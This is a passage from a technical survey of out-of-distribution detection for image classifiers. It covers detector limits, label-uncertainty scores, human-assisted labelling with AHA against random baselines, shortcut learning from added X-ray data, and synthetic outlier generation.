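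Even the oracle made mistakes on the harder collections. Li and colleagues call the gap between its AUROC and 1 an irreducible error, which no detector using those features could remove. A linear oracle only sets a limit for linear rules, but nonlinear rules may do little better. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) fitted both kinds to the features of ImageNet networks, and a linear rule reached an AUROC of 0.989, compared with 0.991 for a small neural network.

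### Why the useful features are hard to choose in advance

Ordinary detectors fell well short of the oracle, partly because they give weight to features unrelated to the gap. Suppose a network has 512 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1 among familiar inputs, and unfamiliar inputs differ in only one of them, by 4. A detector using only that feature would have an AUROC of 0.995. The squared distance over all 512 features averages 512 for familiar inputs and 528 for unfamiliar ones, but random variation in the other features gives it a standard deviation of about 32, so the AUROC drops to about 0.64.

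Li and colleagues measured this loss with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which features vary most. They applied it to familiar and unfamiliar features together and kept the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever number worked best. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two transformer networks, the selection closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle. A team could not expect this gain in practice, because the procedure uses the images that the detector is supposed to find. The selected directions also did not carry over to other cases, as the best 32 for ImageNet-OOD made the same detector worse at recognising textures and iNaturalist images.

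Lee and Kang measured this failure to carry over. They fitted scoring rules to examples of unfamiliar images and tested each rule twice, on other images from the same collection and on images from a collection not used to fit it. The unfitted rule in the table divides the distance to the nearest class by the variance of the distances to all classes. All figures are AUROCs.

| Scoring rule | ImageNet, same collection | ImageNet, new collection | CIFAR-100, same collection | CIFAR-100, new collection |
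|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing fitted | 0.8913 | 0.8913 | 0.8084 | 0.8084 |
| Linear rule on 13 summary measures | 0.9209 | 0.9015 | 0.8523 | 0.8042 |
| Linear rule on all features | 0.9891 | 0.9165 | 0.9451 | 0.7470 |

Most of the apparent gain came from recognising a particular collection. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the rule that could use all features did worse on a new collection than the unfitted rule. On ImageNet it kept an advantage of 0.025, so examples of some unfamiliar images can help a little in finding others.

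Fitting a rule to examples already found is a flaw in a benchmark, but it can be useful in a search for missing data. Once reviewers have found fifty night images, a rule fitted to them should be good at finding the additional night images the team now wants, though it will probably not help the team find a different gap.

Balachandran (2026), an independent researcher, measured the same kind of gap independently on other data in the preprint *Decodable but Not Detectable*, and describes the work as complementary to that of Li and colleagues. Across 19 settings, a linear classifier shown both familiar and unfamiliar examples reached AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector fitted only to familiar data matched it. In one test, a detector looking for office memos among other documents had an AUROC of 0.326, far below chance. The memos had been in the training set, so the detector was right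 to treat them as familiar. After Balachandran removed them and retrained the network, the AUROC was 0.911. A team that tests its detector on a supposed gap in the training data should first confirm that those examples are missing.

### Uncertainty, ensembles and larger networks

Scores based on label uncertainty fail differently, because they can flag familiar photographs whose labels are ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and networks are unsure which one to name. Li and colleagues found that common uncertainty scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The scores also failed to flag striped textures, on which the networks were as confident as on familiar images. Across 14 networks and the three unfamiliar collections, the maximum softmax probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5%.

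Results on text were even worse. A language model trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another accepted as in-distribution about 95% of sentence pairs based on image captions and 83–88% of pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia. But the caption pairs use the same three labels as the training data, so the model may have classified many of them correctly.

Ensembles are meant to reveal missing data because their members disagree where training examples are lacking. Li and colleagues object that this disagreement shrinks as familiar data are added, even though unfamiliar inputs remain just as unfamiliar. They placed a probability distribution over the weights of a final linear layer that distinguished airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the distribution narrowed and detection worsened towards that of a single model. The layer used fixed features, so enough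 data determine all its weights, whereas separately trained networks can agree on all familiar inputs and still differ elsewhere. The objection is therefore probably weaker for ensembles of full networks, though these can still miss unfamiliar inputs on which their members agree.

Larger networks do better, but progress is slow. On ImageNet-OOD, a standard ResNet-50 had an FPR95 of 77% to 82%, depending on the score. DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large network pretrained on images from across the internet, still had an FPR95 of 45% to 56%, and the oracle had an error of more than 5% when using its features. Some other networks improved abruptly after pretraining on ImageNet-21K, but that dataset contains the ImageNet-OOD images, so these networks had already seen them.

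Better accuracy does not guarantee better detection either. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with different methods. Average AUROC rose with accuracy up to 76%, the accuracy of the standard version, and then declined slightly (a rank correlation of −0.08). No detector was best for every training method. A team that retrains its network to fill a gap should therefore test the detector again before relying on it to find the next gap.

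### Outlier exposure and generative models

In outlier exposure, developers train the network to give uncertain answers on a collection of outliers. Li and colleagues tried this with CIFAR-10. Detection improved for most collections of new classes, though not for handwritten digits, and the network's accuracy on altered images of known classes fell by more than 10%. That loss is especially unwelcome to a team with too few night images, because the team wants correct answers at night and the network would give uncertain ones. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* found that outlier exposure, the best method on standard benchmarks, struggled at larger scale.

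An extra class for "anything else" has similar limits. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network did well at assigning bottles and cans to that class, but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups.

Another approach uses generative models to estimate the probability density of an input under the training distribution, $p_{\text{train}}(x)$. Low density is not the same as unfamiliarity, as a simple example from Li and colleagues shows. Let familiar inputs follow a normal distribution around 0 and unfamiliar ones a normal distribution around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs ranks an input by its distance from 0, with an AUROC of 0.855. A model wrongly centred far to the left describes the training data very badly but reaches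 0.921, because it ranks larger numbers as more unfamiliar and the unfamiliar inputs happen to be larger. Real image generators also gave inconsistent results. One diffusion model trained on ImageNet detected iNaturalist images fairly well but failed badly on textures.

The ideal ranking depends on how much more likely an input is under the other distribution than under the training distribution:

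$$\frac{p_{\text{other}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik defend such likelihood ratios as the principled approach. A detector usually has no information about the numerator. But a team with wild data can train a classifier to distinguish its training inputs from its wild inputs, then estimate the ratio from the classifier's output. A high ratio marks inputs that are more common in use than in training, which is close to the definition of a data gap. It would also mark images from a camera with a dirty lens, so people would still have to check the results.

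### New classes or new appearances

Many test collections differ from the training data in both content and style, so it is hard to tell which difference a detector is responding to. Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to separate content from style. They drew its images from the same source as ImageNet-1K and spent 20 hours selecting classes that people could distinguish from the known ones, followed by a six-hour review. A viola, for example, looks too much like a violin to count as new. They ran nine detectors, including four of the scores introduced earlier. The AUROCs below are averages over 13 networks.

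| Score | New classes against familiar photographs | New classes against sketches of known classes | Wrong answers against right ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.798 | 0.464 | 0.869 |
| Energy | 0.799 | 0.399 | 0.831 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.648 | 0.307 | 0.659 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.593 | 0.263 | 0.550 |

The nearest-neighbour distance is the worst of the four scores here, although it was the best of them in the earlier CIFAR-10 comparison. When the mixture includes sketches, every score falls below chance at finding new classes. In 74% of pairs, the nearest-neighbour distance rated a sketch of a known object as more unfamiliar than a photograph of an unknown one.

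Small changes in an image's appearance also had large effects on detector scores. When a photograph of an ostrich was zoomed in, the network still classified it correctly with 98% confidence. The energy score ranked the original photograph as more familiar than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images, but the zoomed version as more familiar than only 83.7%. With two newer detectors, ViM and ReAct, the figure for the zoomed version was about 61%.

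In one test, detectors rated blurred images as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar even when the networks had random weights. These networks had learned nothing, so every AUROC should have been 0.5. Some flags therefore reflect properties of the image that are unrelated to the training set. A team that finds a large group of flagged blurred images could run the same score on an untrained copy of its network. If the images also score high on the copy, the flags are weak evidence of missing data.

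*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* reaches a milder conclusion, that most detectors respond to semantic shift but excessive covariate shift can also affect them. The two findings are compatible, since a detector can respond to new classes in ordinary photographs and still respond more strongly to a change of style.

### Whether flags coincide with errors

An input is out of model scope if the model gets it wrong, wherever the input comes from. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the scope of a model $f$ as the set of inputs on which its answer matches the correct one, $\Omega(x)$:

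$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

With this definition, researchers don't have to decide where a distribution ends. Brightening CIFAR-10 images in steps lowered a network's accuracy from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%. No step is an obvious boundary between familiar and unfamiliar images, but researchers can check whether the network classifies each image correctly.

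The brightened images also show that even a perfect out-of-distribution detector can miss errors and flag many images that the network classifies correctly. On 10,000 original test images, the network makes 630 errors. On their copies at the third level, its accuracy is 55.2%, which means 4,480 errors. A detector that flags all the copies and none of the originals catches 88% of the errors, but the network is right on more than half of the flagged images, so over half the effort of labelling them would go to images that it already handles.

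Guérin and colleagues simulated perfect detectors for 27 collections of unfamiliar images and two network designs. When the unfamiliar images belonged to new classes, the network had by definition misclassified every image the detector flagged. In most tests, the detector still missed more than 7% of all errors, because the networks also made mistakes on familiar images. The share missed depends on how common new classes are. If 100 of 10,000 inputs belong to new classes and the network is 93.7% accurate on the rest, it makes 100 errors on new classes and about 624 on familiar images, so a perfect detector would catch only 14% of the errors.

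This is a serious failure for a safety monitor that should stop wrong answers. It matters less in a search for missing data, because many errors on familiar inputs have other causes, such as ambiguous images or wrong labels, and new kinds of examples would not fix them. A data gap is worth filling only if the training set lacks the inputs and the model handles them badly. The scores can suggest that inputs are missing, but checking the model's performance on them requires correct answers. People usually have to supply these answers, although in atomic simulation a computer can calculate them.

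The choice of score depends on which of the two conditions the team cares about more. In the last column of the table above, correctly classified familiar photographs count as right answers, while misclassified ones and all images of new classes count as wrong. The maximum softmax probability does best in that column, although energy finds new classes equally well. Yang and colleagues found that the largest logit, a close relative of energy, ranked new classes almost exactly as the softmax score did. Its small advantage at finding them came from rating misclassified familiar photographs as more familiar. This makes it worse at catching errors but better at finding new classes, since fewer ambiguous photographs appear near the top of the list. Guérin and colleagues likewise found that the results of their comparison of six detectors changed when they judged the detectors by how well they caught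 errors.

They also suggest fitting the detector without the training examples that the model gets wrong. One of their networks misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, but these were often outliers that widened the region the detector treated as familiar. Leaving out such images raised the share of errors caught by a detector that draws boxes around the training features from 75% to 77%, and the same share of its flags were correct. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set detection thresholds, also judges a detector only by whether it rejects wrong answers.

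Later work has widened the definition. *TRust Your GENerator (TRYGEN)* (2024) tests its detector on a mixture of new classes, altered images, deliberate attacks and the network's ordinary mistakes. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which studies systems that use cameras to guide aircraft to a runway, counts an input as in scope if the model is acceptably accurate on it. This definition also suits numerical outputs that are never exactly right. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) instead counts an input as out of scope if the network's internal representation lacks the meaningful features on which its output normally relies. Developers can check for these features without knowing the correct answer, but the network can still be wrong when all of them are present.

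### Scores as a ranking for people to check

Benchmarks mostly judge detectors as if nobody would check their output, but a team looking for missing data can have people review the highest-scoring inputs. A mediocre detector may be good enough for that. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images come from a gap and that reviewers have time to check 100. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the 100 highest-scoring images include about 12 from the gap at an AUROC of 0.8, roughly what the softmax score achieved on ImageNet-OOD. At 0.537, the figure for the dogs, they include between one and two. A random sample of 100 would include one on average. Most of the highest-scoring images are false alarms at either AUROC, as the earlier base-rate calculation would suggest, but at 0.8 reviewers find about twelve times as many gap images as they would by sampling at random.

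The best detector also depends on how far down the list a team looks. *Out-Of-Distribution Is Not Magic* (Meiri, Dubin and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors on internet traffic, where new encryption methods are making obsolete the older tools that labeled unknown traffic "other". A trained classifier does not do this automatically. Raising the share of traffic rejected from 10% to 30% increased the true detection rate by up to 60%, while the false detection rate could rise by less than 10%. The best detector changed with the rejection rate, so a team should compare detectors at the rate it intends to use. A 30% rate may be worthwhile for a safety filter, but it would give reviewers about 300,000 flagged connections in every million. That is too many to inspect one by one, so they would have to group the connections and examine samples.

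Combining scores might help reviewers find more kinds of gap, but the evidence is mixed. Li and colleagues put the Mahalanobis and softmax scores on a common scale and added them. For some networks, the sum detected textures better than either score alone, but it had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. The sum cannot help where both scores depend on features that the network never learned. Reviewers can quickly dismiss an ordinary photograph flagged by mistake, but they are unlikely to see a photograph of a dog that the network represents as a cat.

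## Experiments that label flagged real inputs and retrain

Retraining shows whether a detector's guidance improves the model if researchers also retrain a comparison model on randomly chosen images. Bai, Zhang and Nowak (2024) made that comparison in one of their experiments on AHA (Adaptive Human-Assisted OOD learning). The method ranks wild data by an out-of-distribution score, people label a small part of it, and the labels are used to retrain both the classifier and the detector.

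### How AHA chooses images to label

AHA starts with a labelled training set and a pool of wild data from three sources:

$$P_{\text{wild}} = (1-\pi_c-\pi_s)\,P_{\text{in}} + \pi_c\,P_{\text{covariate}} + \pi_s\,P_{\text{semantic}}$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the share of images with covariate shift and $\pi_s$ the share with semantic shift. The method receives neither these shares nor the source of each image. In the main experiments, the training set is half of the labelled CIFAR-10 images. The pool is 40% other CIFAR-10 images, 50% CIFAR-10 images with random noise added, and 10% images from an outside collection, such as photographs of textures. An annotator gives each selected image one of the ten class names or marks it as a new class. The setup assumes that the annotator is always right.

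The textures tend to have higher scores than the noisy images, and the noisy images higher scores than the familiar ones, but the three groups overlap. AHA looks for the score at which new classes become as common as known ones. An annotator writes "cat" for a clean cat and a noisy cat alike, so the method has to count both as known. Among the images labelled so far, it picks the threshold

$$\hat\lambda = \arg\max_{\mu}\,\big[\,K(\mu) - N(\mu)\,\big]$$

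where $K(\mu)$ and $N(\mu)$ are the numbers of known-class and new-class images with scores up to $\mu$. Suppose ten labelled images, in order of rising score, are known, known, known, new, known, known, new, new, known, new. The running difference is 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 3, 2. It peaks at the sixth image, so the threshold goes there.

AHA uses half of its labelling budget to find this threshold. It repeatedly labels a random image from the range of scores that may still contain the threshold, recounts, and trims the range slightly. An ordinary binary search would label the middle image and discard half of the range each time, but a single label can mislead here because some noisy cats score higher than some textures. With 50,000 images in the pool and 500 labels for the search, each label shortens the range by about 2%, so the range halves after 32 labels and contains a single image at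 the end. The remaining 500 labels go to the unlabelled images closest to the threshold, 250 on each side.

AHA then retrains by minimising the sum of two losses:

$$R_{\text{classifier}} + \alpha\, R_{\text{detector}}$$

The classifier's loss covers the original training images and the newly labelled images of known classes. The detector's loss penalises rejecting original training images and accepting images that the annotator marked as new. Gradient-based training cannot minimise a count of these mistakes directly because the count changes in jumps, so Bai and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation. They set the weight $\alpha$ to 10.

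All textures receive the same mark, so the network learns to reject them but not to tell them apart. AHA can therefore fill a gap caused by covariate shift, but it does not add new classes to the classifier.

### Why the highest scores can waste labels

In a pool that also contains new classes, most of the highest-scoring images are of those classes. Bai and colleagues compared three ways of choosing 500 images to label from a pool ranked by energy, made up of 30% familiar images, 40% noisy images and 30% textures.

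| Images labelled | Familiar | Noisy | Textures | Accuracy on noisy images | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 0 | 87 | 413 | 85.44% | 8.47% |
| Closest to the usual 95% threshold | 67 | 263 | 170 | 87.55% | 9.50% |
| AHA | 17 | 219 | 264 | 88.80% | 4.69% |

When the highest-scoring images were selected, annotators examined almost six images for every noisy one they found, and the rest could not teach the classifier anything about its ten classes. Starting lower in the ranking isn't enough by itself. In a further test, Bai and colleagues used the images' true identities to start from the highest-scoring noisy image and work down. Textures still took 408 of the 500 labels, because they outnumbered noisy images in that part of the ranking.

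The composition of the labelled set only partly explains the results. Labelling near the usual threshold found more noisy images than AHA did but led to lower accuracy on them, perhaps because noisy images with higher scores improve the classifier most. Similarly, the detector trained with AHA's 264 textures was better than the one trained with 413 textures from the top of the ranking. The detector already rejects textures with extreme scores. Near AHA's threshold, known and new classes are about equally common, so the detector is wrong about many of the images and each label is more likely to correct an error.

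AHA's advantage over top-score selection shrinks as the labeling budget grows. In the same pool, AHA scored 85.07% against 79.77% with 100 labels, and 90.46% against 89.87% with 2,000. A larger budget means labeling images further down the ranking, where the noisy ones are. The difference is still useful for a team with little money for annotation, since AHA did slightly better with 500 labels than top-score selection did with 1,000.

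### How much the score adds to random labels

None of these results compares inputs chosen by the detector with inputs chosen at random. Bai and colleagues make that comparison for the main pool, with textures as the new classes and 1,000 labels.

| Images labelled | Accuracy on noisy images | Accuracy on original test images | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with an energy detector | 75.05% | 94.84% | 52.79% |
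| 1,000 with the highest energy | 88.90% | 94.51% | 7.45% |
| 1,000 at random | 89.22% | 94.84% | 9.45% |
| 1,000 chosen by AHA, using energy | 89.58% | 94.73% | 6.37% |
| 1,000 chosen by AHA, using a gradient-based score | 90.51% | 94.54% | 5.63% |

Labelling randomly chosen images raised accuracy on noisy images by 14.17 percentage points. The best version of AHA raised it by 15.46 points, so random selection accounts for about 92% of the gain. AHA's guidance added the other 1.29 points, which means about 12% fewer errors on noisy images than with random selection. With the energy score, the guidance added only 0.36 points. Labelling the images with the highest energy was slightly worse for the classifier than labelling at random.

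The detector benefited more from the guidance. Its FPR95 was 5.63%, compared with 9.45% with random labels, so it accepted about 40% fewer textures. However, the guidance lowered performance on the original test images by 0.3 points, while random labels did not lower it.

Random labels do so well because the gap is common in this pool. Half of the images are noisy, so a random sample of 1,000 contains about 500 noisy ones, and no selection rule can do much better than that. Guidance should matter far more for a rare gap, as the earlier calculations suggest, but Bai and colleagues compared selection rules on pools where 40% to 60% of the images were noisy. AHA might also need changes for a rare gap. Its threshold balances new classes against all images of known classes, and if few of those were noisy, many of the labels near the threshold could go to clean images.

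The size of the advantage is also uncertain. The standard error of AHA's accuracy over three runs was 0.06 points, but Bai and colleagues do not report one for random labels, and they compare against random labels only for textures. The first version of their paper also contains results that are hard to reconcile with the table. When they varied $\alpha$ between 1 and 9, 1,000 top-score labels from the same mixture gave accuracies between 89.59% and 90.01% and an FPR95 of about 3.2%. Both measures are better than in the top-score row above, and the FPR95 is also better than AHA's. They do not say which score they used. Settings other than the choice of images therefore seem to shift the results by about as much as that choice does.

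AHA looks much stronger against earlier methods, but it used 1,000 labels, while its main rival, SCONE (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023), trains on wild data without any. SCONE uses a margin constraint, which requires the detector to place familiar images well inside the region it accepts. Averaged over five outside collections, AHA reached 90.00% accuracy on noisy images, compared with 84.95% for SCONE, and an FPR95 of 3.54%, compared with 19.33%. On textures, labeling randomly chosen images also beat SCONE, with 89.22% accuracy against 85.56% and an FPR95 of 9.45% against 37.15%. That gain in accuracy is about three quarters of AHA's lead.

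Bai and colleagues report SCONE's FPR95 on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, as 10.86% in their summary of results but 0.08% in the full comparison. The published version still has both values. The lower one is probably a copying error, because it and the AUROC beside it are identical to AHA's, and only 10.86% is consistent with the reported average. Even with 0.08%, SCONE's average would be 17.18%, much worse than AHA's.

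The same experiments show why someone has to look at the images. Outlier exposure, applied to the unlabelled pool, trains the network to give uncertain predictions on everything in it, including noisy images of cats. Accuracy on noisy images fell from 75.05% to 44.71%. Labelling a random sample from the same mixture raised it to 89.22%, because annotators could separate images that the network should classify from those it should reject.

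### Tests on the shift that supplied the labels

In the main experiments, the newly labelled images and the test images contain the same kind of noise. Bai and colleagues repeated the comparison with 19 corruptions, each tested separately. These tests show whether labelling images with one corruption improves performance on that corruption, but not whether a network that has learned from noisy images also copes better with fog.

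The 19 results show how much the benefit depends on the corruption. With house numbers as the new classes, AHA averaged 92.06% accuracy on corrupted images and SCONE 90.29%. On images blurred as if by frosted glass, AHA reached 80.49% and SCONE 69.32%. In fog, both reached about 94.7%, roughly their accuracy on clean images. SCONE did this without any labels, so foggy images were hardly worth labeling, even though a detector might flag them as unfamiliar.

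AHA also leads a comparison on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. The researchers train each method on three of the styles and test it on the fourth. AHA averaged 92.7%, and the next best method, HYPO, averaged 89.0%. On cartoons the difference was almost nine points. The other methods are domain-generalisation methods, which are designed to work on styles absent from their training data, whereas AHA is designed to label images from the environment where the model will be used. Bai and colleagues do not say which PACS images it labelled, or how many. The three training styles already have labels, so the images were most likely in the fourth style. If so, AHA had labelled examples of the test style that the other methods lacked. A fairer comparison would be with an ordinary network trained on the same number of random images in that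 style.

On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, AHA reached 72.74% accuracy on images with covariate shift, while SCONE reached 65.34%. AHA was less accurate than SCONE on ordinary images, at 86.02% against 87.64%. This comparison also has no random-selection baseline, so we can't tell how much of AHA's gain came from having labels and how much came from using guidance to choose which inputs to label.

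### Choosing images by their gradients

A related study by some of the same researchers, Bai, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback*, also uses a gradient-based score, like the most accurate version of AHA. A gradient here is a list of numbers that describes how each of the network's weights would have to change to reduce the loss on an image. The method first averages the gradients of the labelled training images to get $\bar\nabla$. For each wild image $x_i$, it treats the network's own prediction $\hat y_i$ as the correct label, computes the gradient and subtracts the average. It then finds the direction $v$ along which these differences are largest overall. The score is the squared length of each difference along that direction:

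$$\tau_i = \big\langle \nabla \ell(f(x_i), \hat y_i) - \bar\nabla,\; v \big\rangle^2$$

The wild data determine $v$, so the score adapts to the most prominent shift in the pool. This could be a weakness when searching for rare gaps. Suppose a network has only two weights, and the gradients of 100 wild images differ from the average by (3, 1), while the gradient of one other image differs by (−1, 3). Then $v$ points along (3, 1), and each of the 100 images has a score of 10. The other image has a score of 0 because its gradient differs in a direction perpendicular to $v$, even though it is just as far from the average.

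Bai, Du and colleagues consider labelling either the highest-scoring images, images near the boundary of the familiar data, or a mixture. Their training objective is essentially the same as AHA's. They report an accuracy 5.82 points higher than SCONE's on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and an average FPR95 15.16 points lower. AHA's average improvements over SCONE were 5.05 points in accuracy and 15.79 points in FPR95. Labels helped in both studies, but these figures again compare a method with labels to one without. The two studies and SCONE also share a first author and a benchmark, so they are not independent replications.

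The study adds a theoretical bound on the classifier's error under covariate shift. One of its terms, which reflects the limited number of labels, is

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m_c) + \log(2/\delta)}{m_c}}$$

where $m_c$ is the number of labelled images with covariate shift, $d$ is the VC dimension of the classifier and $1-\delta$ is the probability that the bound holds. With 500 such images, $\delta = 0.05$ and a VC dimension of only 10, this term is already about 2.1. An error rate cannot exceed 1, and neural networks have far higher VC dimensions, so the bound says nothing useful at these label counts. It also becomes tighter when the selected images produce gradients similar to those of the training images. Selecting the highest scores favours images whose gradients differ most, so the bound does not obviously justify that choice. A revised version appeared in 2025 in *Transactions on Machine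 Learning Research*.

### Active learning when some classes are unknown

An active learner that selects uncertain images can also use its labeling budget on images of new classes, such as electric scooters. Discarding images with high out-of-distribution scores before selecting uncertain ones would remove many of the scooters, but also bicycles at night, which may be the images that the training set lacks.

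Selecting images therefore has two conflicting aims, which are to find images that the classifier can learn from and to avoid images outside its classes. *Pareto Optimization for Active Learning under Out-of-Distribution Data Scenarios* (Zhan, Dai and colleagues, 2023) uses Pareto optimisation, which looks for choices that no alternative beats on every aim at once. There is less of a conflict in AHA because each scooter that an annotator marks as new helps to train the detector, so the label is wasted only if the team does not need a better detector.

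The conflict was mild in AHA's main experiment because only a tenth of the pool belonged to new classes. Four simple scores (least confidence, entropy, energy and the margin between the two most probable classes) beat random selection when AHA used them to place its threshold. The margin score gave 90.10% accuracy on noisy images and the lowest FPR95 of any score, 4.15%. It needs only the network's output probabilities, so a team could try it before computing gradients for every image.

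### When additional real data teach a shortcut

Adding correctly labelled real images can still make a model worse. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to recognise diseases in chest X-rays from four large public datasets, treating each as one hospital. They trained a network on one hospital's images, added images from a second, and tested on both. The added images fill a real gap in the training data because the test includes the second hospital.

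Compton and colleagues split the test images into four groups, with and without the disease at each hospital, and recorded the accuracy of the worst group. Adding the second hospital's images lowered that accuracy in 47 of 108 combinations of hospitals and diagnoses, or 43%. When they cut the combined dataset to the size of the original one, accuracy fell in 51% of combinations. Part of the benefit of adding a hospital therefore came from having more images.

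These percentages count declines of any size, and random variation between training runs would produce declines about half the time even if the added images made no difference. The pattern of the errors is more informative, and it suggests a shortcut. Pneumonia appears in 6.82% of the images in the MIMIC dataset and 1.31% of those in the NIH dataset. A network trained on both can reduce its loss by recognising the hospital from traces of its equipment and predicting pneumonia more readily for MIMIC images. This improves accuracy for MIMIC images with pneumonia and NIH images without it, but reduces accuracy for the other two groups, including the roughly 1,500 NIH images that show pneumonia. In 37 of the 47 declines, accuracy rose for the groups that the shortcut favours and fell for the others.

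The effect varied by disease. Additional data often hurt with pneumonia but almost always helped with an enlarged heart, even though the frequency of both conditions differs greatly between hospitals. Compton and colleagues suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to see, so the network relies less on cues about which hospital an image came from.

Images flagged by a detector could create the same problem, though no detector chose these X-rays. Suppose 30% of a team's daytime images contain pedestrians, but only 3% of its newly labelled night images do. The network may learn to treat darkness as evidence that nobody is there. The detector could cause this imbalance, for example by flagging dark, empty roads more readily than lit crossings. Average accuracy at night might rise while the network misses more pedestrians. The team would notice only if it tested night images with and without pedestrians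 separately. AHA's benchmark is unlikely to reveal this failure, because its noisy images come from CIFAR-10, where every class is equally common, and Bai and colleagues report only average accuracy.

A common remedy is to discard images until the disease is equally frequent in both sources. Compton and colleagues found that this often helps, but that it sometimes left the worst group with lower accuracy than training on one hospital or on both without balancing. It can also waste data, since lowering the frequency of pneumonia in MIMIC to that in NIH would require discarding about 82% of the MIMIC images that show it. A team short of night images with pedestrians would do better to collect more of them than to discard daytime ones.

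## Experiments that generate outliers to train the detector

AHA's annotators improved its detector by marking real photographs of textures as new. Developers can also generate images for the detector to reject, which requires neither wild data nor annotators. These synthetic outliers have no class labels, so they can teach a network to recognize that an input is unfamiliar but not how to classify it correctly. For example, a network that has learned to reject generated night streets is no better at finding pedestrians in them. Synthetic outliers can help fill data gaps only indirectly, by improving the detector so that it finds more of the real inputs the training set lacks.

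### What outliers do to a classifier's probabilities

Outlier exposure adds a term for outliers to the usual training loss. With $K$ classes, a common version is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log p_c(x)\Big]$$

The first term is small when the network gives the correct label $y$ a high probability. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability, $1/K$.

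The formula also shows what happens if a generated "outlier" looks like a familiar input. Suppose there are ten classes, $\lambda$ is 1, and a certain kind of horse image is equally common among the training images and the outliers. The network cannot tell the two groups apart, so it minimizes the loss by giving "horse" a probability of $(1+0.1)/(1+1) = 0.55$ and every other class 0.05. If such horses appear only among the outliers, every class gets 0.1 and the network's choice of label is arbitrary. A generator therefore has to make images that resemble the training data enough to be useful for training but don't show the known classes.

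### Moving encoded training points outward

Random changes to pixels mostly produce noise. Möller, Botache and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Detection and Generation using Soft Brownian Offset Sampling and Autoencoders*, instead change inputs after an autoencoder has encoded them. Their sampler starts from a randomly chosen encoded training example $z$ and repeatedly adds a random step:

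$$z \leftarrow z + d^{+}\left(\frac{s}{\lVert s\rVert} + n\right), \qquad s, n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Here $d^+$ sets the step size. After each step, the sampler measures the distance from $z$ to the nearest encoded training example and stops once that distance reaches a chosen minimum. In the soft version, but not the hard one, the sampler may also stop early at random, which leaves some points closer to the data than the minimum. The decoder then turns the final $z$ into an image. A simpler alternative places outliers on a sphere around the data, but if the data form two interlocking crescents, the sphere misses the empty space between them.

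Möller and colleagues trained detectors on handwritten digits and tested them on NotMNIST, a collection of letters in many fonts. Averaged over five runs, the AUROC was 0.9685 without synthetic outliers, 0.9843 with the soft version, 0.9888 with the sphere and 0.9908 with the hard version. Even the smallest gain halves the share of wrongly ranked pairs. The soft version may have helped least because some points that stop early still decode to ordinary digits. The three methods were compared only with a detector trained without outliers, so the test doesn't show whether placing outliers carefully works better than using, say, images of random noise.

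The same sampler can also generate unusual behaviour. It produced new five-second paths from the recorded head positions of cyclists at an intersection. The paths looked plausible when the minimum distance was small, but some probably ran through a building when it was largest. Möller and colleagues suggest using such paths to test systems that predict where cyclists will go. A realistic path could also serve as a labelled training example, since its later part is the correct prediction for its earlier part, but they did not retrain a predictor to test this.

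### Generating what an existing detector misses

An autoencoder "watchdog" protects a classifier by rejecting every input whose reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. A low threshold rejects too many familiar inputs, while a high one accepts outliers that resemble them. *Cascade Watchdog* (Amigo, Bui and colleagues, 2021) keeps the autoencoder and adds a second network that checks the inputs the autoencoder accepts.

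To train this second network, they generate one image from each training digit. The generator's loss pushes the image towards a set distance from the original digit and a set reconstruction error, and penalises overshooting twice as heavily as falling short. With the best setting, the generated images had an average reconstruction error of 4.14, below the autoencoder's threshold of 5. The autoencoder alone would therefore have accepted a typical generated image, so these images are examples of the outliers it misses.

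The test outliers were 10,000 pictures of clothing, of which the autoencoder caught 9,347. Of the remaining 653, the second network caught 40% on average without rejecting any test digits, or 77% if it wrongly rejected 3% of the digits. This raised the share of outliers caught from 93.5% to 96.1% or 98.5%, respectively. The clothing that both networks missed had ovals, angles and strokes like those of digits. Amigo and colleagues chose the generator's setting based on the results of the whole procedure and don't mention using separate outliers to choose it, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic.

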